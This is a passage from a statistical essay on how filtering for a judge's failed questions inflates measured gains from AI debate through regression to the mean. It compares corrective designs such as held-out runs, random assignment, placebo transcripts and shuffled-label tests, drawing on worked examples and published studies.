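2. List the questions the judge fails in X, and take their baseline from Y.
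3. List the questions the judge fails in Y, and take their baseline from X.
4. Run debates on every question that appears on either list.
5. For each list, subtract its baseline from its accuracy after debate, then average the two differences.

With a single run in each half, each list in the example would have about 400 questions, and 263 would appear on both, so the experimenter needs about 537 debates instead of 400. Both lists have an expected baseline of 34.25%, so swapping doesn't change the result on average, but it makes the result less dependent on one lucky or unlucky run. The two differences share many questions and debates, so the experimenter can't treat them as independent when calculating the margin of error.

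Merging the lists and averaging all the no-debate answers to the 537 questions would make debate look 13 points better than it is. Each question is on a list because the judge got it wrong at least once, so the merged baseline would be 25.5%, whereas a new no-debate run on the same questions would score 38.5%.

Parikh swapped halves for a different task, identifying the model behind an online service from its one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color". To find the most revealing of the 66 prompts that all 94 models had answered eight times, Parikh chose prompts using half of each model's answers, scored them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Choosing and scoring prompts on the same answers would have made prompts that happened to separate the models in that sample look better than they were. Ten chosen prompts, with two answers to each, identified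 the right model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones.

The two halves had only four of their first ten prompts in common, though. Parikh attributes this to many prompts carrying similar information, so that the winners depend on the sample. In a debate experiment, the list of failed questions will probably also change from run to run. Swapping halves gives a fair estimate of how much debate helps on questions picked this way, but it doesn't produce a definitive list of hard questions.

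### A separate filtering judge

Held-out filtering works badly for people, who would have to answer the same question three times and would probably remember it. Experimenters can instead have judge A answer all the questions, keep the ones A gets wrong, and measure only judge B on them, with and without debate. In the story experiments, the timed readers who picked out QuALITY's hard questions served as judge A. A cheap model can also serve as judge A, which saves human judges' time.

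B's accuracy on the kept questions depends on how far the two judges find the same questions hard. Write p_A and p_B for their success probabilities on a question, and μ_A and μ_B for the averages over the whole pool. If the judges answer independently once the question is given, the share of questions that A fails and B gets right is E[(1−p_A)p_B]. Dividing by the share that A fails gives:

B's accuracy on A's failures = E[(1−p_A)p_B] / (1−μ_A)

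The average of the product p_A p_B equals μ_A μ_B plus the covariance of p_A and p_B, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Substituting this gives:

B's accuracy on A's failures = μ_B − Cov(p_A, p_B) / (1−μ_A)

Suppose both judges have a 60% baseline in the 1,000-question example. If they have the same success probability on every question, the covariance is the variance from the original retest formula, 0.103, and B scores 34.25%, just as A would if it answered again. If their success probabilities are unrelated, the covariance is zero and B scores 60%, because the filter doesn't select questions that are harder than average for B.

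B may also just be a better judge. Suppose B matches A on the known and misleading questions but has an 80% chance of being right on the ones that A guesses. B's baseline is then 72% over the full pool and 49.25% on the questions A got wrong. The fair baseline for the debates is B's accuracy on those kept questions, not A's 0% or B's 72%, so B must still be run on them without debate. One run is enough, because B's answers had no part in the selection.

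Even when the filtering judge is a closely related model, how often the two judges fail on the same questions can vary greatly between tests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured the correlation between five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in which questions they got right. It was 0.94 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If judges A and B have equal accuracy μ and correlation r, the formula for B's score on A's failures reduces to μ(1−r). With 60% accuracy, B would score under 4% at a correlation of 0.94 and 36% at 0.40.

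An advantage of filtering with a separate judge is that B, the judge being tested, starts with some right answers among the kept questions, so a misleading debate can lower B's score. But the filter still removes most of the questions that both judges find easy, and so removes most of the right answers that a debate could change to wrong ones.

### Repeated failures

In the example, even if the experimenter keeps only questions the judge gets wrong three times in a row, the judge's accuracy still rises by about 20 points just from asking again. The debates would bring accuracy on these questions to about 40%, so an experimenter who compared this with 0% would report twice the real effect.

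A stricter filter is more useful for changing which questions remain. Misleading questions make up 45% of the questions the judge fails once and 74% of those it fails three times in a row. An experimenter who wants to know whether debate can correct persistent mistakes, and not just bad guesses, therefore has a good reason to require several failures. However, the stricter filter leaves only 196 of the 1,000 questions, and those still need a held-out run.

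The calculation also assumes that each failure is independent evidence. Johnson and George, in *Effect of regression to the mean in the presence of within‐subject variability*, describe an earlier proposal to reduce regression by measuring each subject several times, and note that it assumes independent measurement errors. Senn made a similar criticism of averaging several readings taken before treatment. Readings from one short period can all share the same temporary error, which averaging won't remove.

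If the judge runs at temperature zero with a fixed prompt, the second and third failures may add little information to the first. For a judge as sensitive to answer order as Qwen 3 8B, requiring failure in both orders is a much better test than requiring ten failures in one order.

Doctors have the same problem with cholesterol tests. In *Estimating an Individual's True Cholesterol Level and Response to Intervention*, Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1991) advise spacing measurements one to eight weeks apart, long enough for ordinary fluctuations to show but too short for the patient's true level to change. They also cite a simulation in which doctors repeated the test for everyone with a raised first result and used the average. This cut the share of people placed in the wrong risk category from 16% to 11%, so most of the errors remained.

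### Random assignment

Medical researchers usually deal with regression by using a control group. They can select patients by a first reading and then randomly assign them to treatment or control, so both groups should regress by about the same amount (*The mean side of the force*, Cambridge University Press, 2022).

An experimenter can keep only the questions the judge first got wrong, then toss a coin for each one to decide whether the judge answers it again after a debate or without one. With 200 of the example's questions in each group, the expected difference between the groups is again 18.5 points.

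This suits human judges, since nobody has to answer a question both with and without a debate. If some people remember their answers from the filtering run, that will happen in both groups. It also makes Senn's condition easier to meet, because the two groups can answer in the same week and under the same conditions. A deterministic model judge still needs a slightly different no-debate prompt.

Random assignment is less precise, because the groups contain different questions and one group may be harder by chance. The difference in the example would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 3 if the judge answered all 400 questions both ways. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends stratified randomisation, in which researchers group participants by characteristics they know beforehand, then randomise within each group. All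 the kept questions have the same score in the filtering run, so a debate experimenter would have to group them by something else, such as subject or the judge's confidence.

### Choosing questions without looking at individual answers

All of these designs discard questions the judge first got right, so they can't show how debate affects the judge overall. An experimenter who wants to measure that effect has to include those questions too.

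One way is to pick a hard subject or source and keep all of its questions. If the experimenter picks it before seeing any scores, the choice can't depend on the judge's luck. Picking the subject with the lowest score brings back some regression, but usually not much, because luck averages out over many questions. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from ten equally hard subjects with 100 questions each. Chance would make the lowest-scoring subject look about 6 points worse than it is, far less than the 34-point error from picking individual failures, and a new baseline run would remove it. The drawback is that even hard subjects, like Carro and colleagues' unfamiliar topics, contain questions the judge can already answer.

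The other way is to keep every question and report changes in both directions. The filtering run is then a fair baseline for overall accuracy, since its lucky answers are still there to offset its unlucky ones. A second no-debate run isn't needed for the overall effect, but it helps to interpret the changes:

| Change since the filtering run | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
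| Asked again without debate | 137 | 137 | 0 |
| Asked again with debate | 211 | 131 | +80 |

After the debates, 211 wrong answers became right and 131 right answers became wrong. The top row shows that most of those changes would have happened anyway. Compared with asking the judge again, debate produced 74 more corrections and 6 fewer new errors.

The top row matters most when an experimenter reports the two groups separately. Denke and Frantz (1993), in *Response to a cholesterol-lowering diet*, studied whether people with high cholesterol respond more to a change of diet. In the raw readings, cholesterol fell by 25% in people who started high and by 5% in people who started low. After correction for regression to the mean, the falls were 18% and 11%. The high group still responded more, but by 7 points rather than 20. The same distortion is stronger in the debate example, where debate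 seems to raise accuracy by 53 points on the questions the judge first got wrong and lower it by 22 on the rest, when the real effects are gains of 18.5 points and 1 point.

Running 1,000 debates may be too expensive. A chapter from Colorado State University on experiments with AI programs suggests ranking the problems by their first score and rerunning every tenth one, so that the smaller set has a similar spread of scores. For right-or-wrong answers, this means sampling failures and successes in their original proportions. A set of 100 questions from the example would contain 40 that the judge first got wrong and 60 that it got right.

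An experimenter who is mainly interested in the failures can sample them at a higher rate than the successes and weight the results to correct for it. In the example, the experimenter could run debates on all 400 failures and a random 100 of the 600 successes, counting each of those 100 six times. The judge would get about 78 of the 100 right, which counts as 469 of the 600. Adding the 211 right answers among the failures gives 680, the total expected from 1,000 debates. The experiment needs only 500 debates, but luck among the 100 successes would typically move the estimate of overall accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

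An experimenter can also combine designs, for instance by requiring two failures and then assigning the remaining questions at random.

| Design | Removes the rise from asking again? | Measures harm to answers that were right at first? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out filtering | Yes, if the held-out run meets Senn's condition | No | Another no-debate run on the kept questions |
| Swapped halves | Yes, on the same condition | No | More debates |
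| Separate filtering judge | Only if the evaluated judge has its own baseline | Partly | The kept questions may not be hard for the evaluated judge |
| Repeated failures | No, only reduces it | No | Far fewer questions |
| Random assignment | Yes | No | Less precision |
| Subject or source chosen in advance | Yes | Yes, within that subject or source | Many easy questions remain |
| Every question, or a weighted sample | Yes | Yes | More debates, or less precision |

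## How much of a reported gain could selection explain?

Suppose a published study kept only the questions its judge first got wrong, never asked the judge those questions again without debate, and reports how many the judge got right after debate. Some unknown part of the gain is then regression to the mean. A reader can still put limits on that part, but how tight they are depends on what else the study reports and whether anyone can still run the judge.

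### With only the baseline accuracy

By the retest formula, accuracy on failed questions rises from 0 to μ(1−ρ) when the judge answers them again. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the rise is between 0 and μ, so a gain larger than μ can't come from selection alone. A reader can often work out μ even if the study doesn't state it, because the filter discards exactly the questions the judge got right. If a study started with 1,000 questions and kept 400, μ was 60%.

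This limit is most useful when the baseline is low. If a judge gets 15% of a set of open-ended questions right unaided, and 40% of its failures right after debate, at least 25 of those 40 points come from something other than selection. The limit is weak for two-choice questions, since even a judge that guesses has a μ of 50%. In the 1,000-question example, the judge scored 52.75% after debate, which is below its μ of 60%, so we can't rule out from μ alone that the debates had no effect.

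It helps to work backwards. If A is the accuracy after debate on the kept questions, selection explains the whole gain when μ(1−ρ) equals A, which happens at:

break-even ρ = 1 − A/μ

Debate helped on the kept questions if the real ρ is higher than the break-even value, which in the example is 1 − 0.5275/0.6, or about 0.12. The estimates for the four JudgeBench judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.95, although the estimate for Qwen 3 8B fell to about 0.2 when the answer order changed. A reader could therefore be fairly confident that the debates helped, but would not know how much.

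Carro and colleagues didn't filter on failure in their study of human judges, but we can use their counts to calculate what a filter would have produced. Across the three sets of people who read debates, 167 of 324 first chose the wrong answer, and 58 of those 167 chose the right one afterwards. If the study had kept only those 167, it would have reported a gain of 34.7 points, from 0% to 34.7%. The baseline was 48.5%, so the break-even ρ is about 0.28.

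| If ρ were | Selection would explain | Left for debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5 points | −13.7 points |
| 0.28 | 34.7 points | 0 |
| 0.5 | 24.2 points | 10.5 points |
| 0.7 | 14.5 points | 20.2 points |
| 0.9 | 4.8 points | 29.9 points |

People gave both answers in one sitting and probably remembered the first, so a very low ρ is unlikely. The only estimate for human judges so far is a rough 0.7 from the consultancy sessions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which involved different people and questions.

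The unfiltered counts allow a check on that figure. If ρ is 0.7, answering again should turn about 24 wrong answers right and about 24 right answers wrong. The counts show 25 people switching from a right answer to a wrong one, so 0.7 fits well, provided the debates caused or prevented few such changes. The roughly 34 corrections beyond the expected 24 would then be due to the debates. A study that kept only the initially wrong answers would have no record of the 25 losses, so its readers couldn't make this check.

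### With two baseline runs

If a study has published the individual answers from two no-debate runs on all its questions, a reader can calculate retest accuracy directly, as the share of first-run failures that the judge got right in the second run. The reader can also calculate the share of second-run failures that the judge got right in the first run. Combining the two estimates reduces the standard error from about 2.4 points to about 1.9 in the 1,000-question example.

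Estimating ρ is more useful when the two runs come from elsewhere, such as another study of the same judge on similar questions, or when only a summary like the agreement rate is available. The reader can then use that estimate with the study's own μ to calculate μ(1−ρ). For a judge with a baseline of 60%, an error of 0.1 in ρ changes the result by 6 percentage points, so it's worth trying a range of values.

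Correlating the answers before debate with the answers after it doesn't give a reliable estimate of ρ, though every debate study has the data to do it. Fontanari and Santos (2025) explain in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* that one measurement before a treatment and one after can't separate random error from real differences in how individuals respond. They study questions like whether lizards with poor heat tolerance gain more tolerance than others after being kept warm.

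In the 1,000-question example, the correlation between answers before and after debate is about 0.27, while the true ρ is 0.43. Debate lowers the correlation by helping on some questions and hurting on others. Using 0.27 as ρ would raise the estimated retest accuracy from 34% to 44%, and would attribute less than 9 points of the gain to debate when the real effect is 18.5.

Fontanari and Santos also find that a correction Kelly and Price popularised among biologists is biased, and that an older, unbiased one is too variable to be very useful in small or moderate datasets. They recommend leaving the data uncorrected and comparing the result with the one expected, given the measurements' known repeatability, if the treatment worked equally for everyone.

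This comparison is easy when answers are either right or wrong. If debate had no effect, the gain on questions the judge first got wrong and the loss on questions it first got right would add up to 1−ρ, or 57 points in the example. They actually add up to about 75, because debate's real effect is a gain of 18.5 points on the first group and only 1 point on the second, a difference of 17.5 points. But the comparison requires debates on both groups and an estimate of ρ from repeated baseline runs.

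### Asking the kept questions again

If the judge is still available, it can be asked the kept questions again without debate, and its accuracy on this retest can be subtracted from its accuracy with debate. Held-out filtering uses the same measurement but plans it into the study. With 400 questions and a retest accuracy of 34%, the standard error is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 400), or about 2.4 points. This is slightly more than the 2 points given for held-out filtering because it also includes chance variation in which questions the dataset contains.

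The score after debate is uncertain too. In the example, the difference of 18.5 points has a standard error of about 3 points, so its 95% interval is roughly 12 to 25 points. The interval is wide, but it excludes both 0 and the 52.75 points a filtered report would have shown.

One repeat run may misrepresent how much results change by chance. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on its own answers lets it solve new problems, using an untrained copy as a control. On mathematics competition problems, each model had 128 attempts per problem. The untrained copy failed every attempt on 25 of the problems, but when the researchers ran it again unchanged, it solved 7 of those 25.

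In one comparison, requiring two successes removed all seven false gains, because the untrained model had solved each of those problems exactly once in 128 attempts. But the study contained eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which form 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, the two-success rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as new gains, and 13.6% in the worst pair. Xu and colleagues dropped the rule, pooled the eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem against that baseline.

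The eleven evaluations required no extra runs, because every training method started from the same untrained model, and that model was evaluated each time. A debate study that measures a model judge's unaided answers separately for each debate format also has extra baseline runs. An experimenter can average them, provided the average excludes the run used to select the questions.

Re-asking also requires the same judge. A company may have updated or withdrawn a commercial model since the study. A newer version with a higher μ would usually get more of the old failures right, so using it would lead us to overestimate how much of the gain came from selection.

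### When the debate prompt changes answers by itself

The upper limit of μ is based on the assumption that the judge would be equally accurate in both runs if debate did nothing. The prompt around a debate can make this assumption false, for instance by encouraging the judge to reason for longer. If that prompt, with no useful arguments in it, would give the judge an accuracy of μ′ on the whole set, the rise on the failed questions could be as large as μ′, even if μ is much lower.

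The limit also fails if ρ is negative, which could happen if the judge learned that its first answers were wrong.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, show how much a prompt can do. They studied a different kind of debate, in which ten copies of a small model answer a problem, read each other's reasoning, revise their answers over two more rounds, and take a vote. There is no separate judge. Their two control conditions are a good model for debate experiments with one:

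- In **isolated self-correction**, each copy saw its own previous answer and the same instruction to revise, but nothing from the other copies.
- In the **noise** condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems in place of reasoning about its own.

The experiments used GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with large numbers, and difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Qwen2.5 answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems in each of three runs. The other combinations of model and dataset used 100 questions per run.

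| Model and test | One copy, one answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, multiple choice | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
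| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Qwen2.5's accuracy on mathematics more than doubled after debate, but it did so in both control conditions too. Self-correction did better than debate in all six rows, although the two Llama differences weren't statistically significant.

The first row also shows that the limit of μ can fail. A single copy got 74.4% of the problems wrong. To reach 61.0% overall, self-correction must have got at least 48% of those problems right, even if it kept every answer that was right at first. The limit was only 25.6%, so a reader relying on it would have credited debate with the rest.

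Part of that rise comes from comparing one copy with a vote among ten, but voting can't explain most of it. In the first round, at least one of the ten copies was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote could have scored higher than that. The remaining 21 points came from the later rounds. The original prompt had told the model to answer in at most four lines. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single copy more space and told it to work carefully and check its calculations, it scored 43.5%.

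### Choosing a placebo transcript

Experiments with a judge can use this kind of control by having the judge read a placebo transcript before answering the kept questions again. Suppose the judge in the 1,000-question example scored 40% on those questions after the placebo. Of the 52.75-point gain after debate, 34.25 points would come from asking again, 5.75 from the prompt and the extra text, and 12.75 from the arguments. The 40% is invented, but a real experiment could report its gain in the same three parts.

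If the judge is deterministic, the placebo also serves as the repeat run. Running several different placebos per question would show which of the judge's errors are near-ties.

A good placebo is hard to write. A debate about another question has the right length and style, but the judge may notice that it's irrelevant and ignore it, or it may help the judge by accident. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that the unrelated solutions in their noise condition supplied useful arithmetic steps. They suggest shuffled sentences or random tokens as a stricter control, but those look nothing like a debate. Having both debaters restate their answers at length without giving reasons would keep the topic and format, though one debater may still sound more confident than the other.

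A placebo can also distract the judge and lower its accuracy, and subtracting that lower score makes debate look more helpful than it was. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama scored 45.0% after debate, 43.7% after noise and 47.7% after self-correction. Debate therefore appears to help slightly compared with noise but to hurt compared with self-correction. These differences could be due to chance, but they show why an experimenter should report a plain repeat run alongside the placebo.

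### Shuffled labels and the SkillsBench audit

We can also find out how much of a gain selection alone can produce by deliberately removing the treatment effect and rerunning the whole analysis. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, did this for coding agents rather than debate, but the selection problem is the same.

Zhang and Long studied SkillsBench, a benchmark that measures whether "skills" (folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load) help agents complete programming and data tasks. Each combination of agent and task, which they call a cell, had up to three runs with the skills and three without. They analysed 7,554 runs in 1,421 cells. Skills raised the average score from 30.1% to 48.8%, but appeared to lower the score in 169 cells.

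Those losses seemed concentrated where the agent already did well. To test this, Zhang and Long repeatedly set aside one run per condition in each cell and used the other runs to pick cells that scored at least 80% without skills. In the runs used for picking, skills lowered the score in these cells by an average of 16.1 points. In the runs set aside, the drop was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1. The cells had been picked partly because of lucky runs without skills, which exaggerated the loss in the same way that keeping only failures exaggerates a gain.

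A filter that keeps only failures would keep the 823 cells where the agent failed every run without skills. Skills raised the score in 365 of these and left it unchanged in 458. They couldn't lower it, because a score can't fall below zero, so looking only at these cells would make skills seem harmless.

Some of the apparent harm remained on retesting. When Zhang and Long picked cells because skills had seemed to lower the score, the average loss was 56.2 points in the runs used for picking and 9.9 points (interval 2.7 to 16.8) in the runs set aside. They caution against treating the ratio of these two losses as the share of harm that is real, because the group mixes cells with different effects.

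Zhang and Long used the shuffled-label test to check rules for deciding when to load a skill. One simple rule was to skip the skills whenever the agent scored at least 80% without them. On the recorded runs, this rule and two more complex ones appeared to beat always loading skills by 2 to 3 points. Zhang and Long then shuffled the "with skills" and "without skills" labels among the runs in each cell, which removes any real effect of skills, and repeated the evaluation. The same rules appeared to gain 4.5 to 6.5 points. On runs set aside from the start, none of the rules made a significant difference.

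The rules looked good because the same lucky runs were used both to decide whether to use skills and to score that decision. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time, with or without skills. It will pass all three runs without skills 34% of the time. The rule then skips the skills and scores 100%, although the agent would average 70% in new runs. Over many such cells, this luck adds about 10 points. The false gain was probably larger in the shuffled data because real skills usually help, so skipping them lowers the score in the real data but not in the shuffled data.

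A debate experimenter can run the same test with one answer from before the debate and one from after. The experimenter tosses a coin for each question to decide whether to swap the two answers, then applies the failure filter and calculates the gain. In the 1,000-question example, the gain after this shuffling would average 47.5 points and typically vary by about 1.4 points by chance. The gain in the real data is 52.75 points, so the debates had some effect.

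Selection contributed 34.25 points, not the 47.5 that shuffling produced. Shuffling treats every change of answer as noise, including changes the debates caused, so it can show that the debates had an effect but understates its size. It also has to be done before filtering, which requires debates on the questions the judge first got right. A study that ran debates only on questions the judge first got wrong can't use it.

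### Correcting a selected score

Machine-learning researchers encountered noisy selection with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A team led by Benjamin Recht followed the original procedure to build a new test set and check whether image classifiers had been fitted too closely to the old one. The classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, even though the team had matched its photographs to the old ones on "selection frequency", the share of human annotators who agree that a label fits.

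Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to that matching. The replication team had estimated each photograph's selection frequency from about ten annotators. The new photographs came from a pool that was worse on average than ImageNet, so a high score there was more often due to luck. The average selection frequency was originally measured at 73% for the new set and 71% for the old one. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new annotators, the averages were 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the old one.

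Three methods of correcting for selection reduced the accuracy gap, which averaged 11.7 points. Matching again on the new measurements reduced it to 5.7 points, but measurements from 40 annotators are still noisy, so matching on them brings back some of the bias. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how a result changes when each annotator is left out in turn, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A model of the true selection frequencies, built from Beta distributions, reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By that last estimate, selection explained about 8 of the 11.7 points.

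Shrinkage corrects a selected score by moving it towards the overall average, and μ(1−ρ) is a simple case. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested shrinkage on models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) corrected the top scores on model leaderboards by repeatedly drawing smaller random samples of the tasks, re-ranking the models, and measuring how much the winner's score was inflated. In tests on separate halves of the tasks, this cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

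Both methods correct for choosing a winning system, not for choosing questions. The leaderboard method would not correct for a failure filter based on one answer per question, because each resampled question keeps its recorded answer and the failures still score 0%. Shrinkage can also be applied to question selection, but only with a ρ from repeated runs, and it corrects the average without showing which failures were bad luck.

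Hu and Tang also scored the first and final instructions on 64 new items. This removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. If a judge were asked 64 failed questions once more and got 34% right, the standard error would also be about 6 points.
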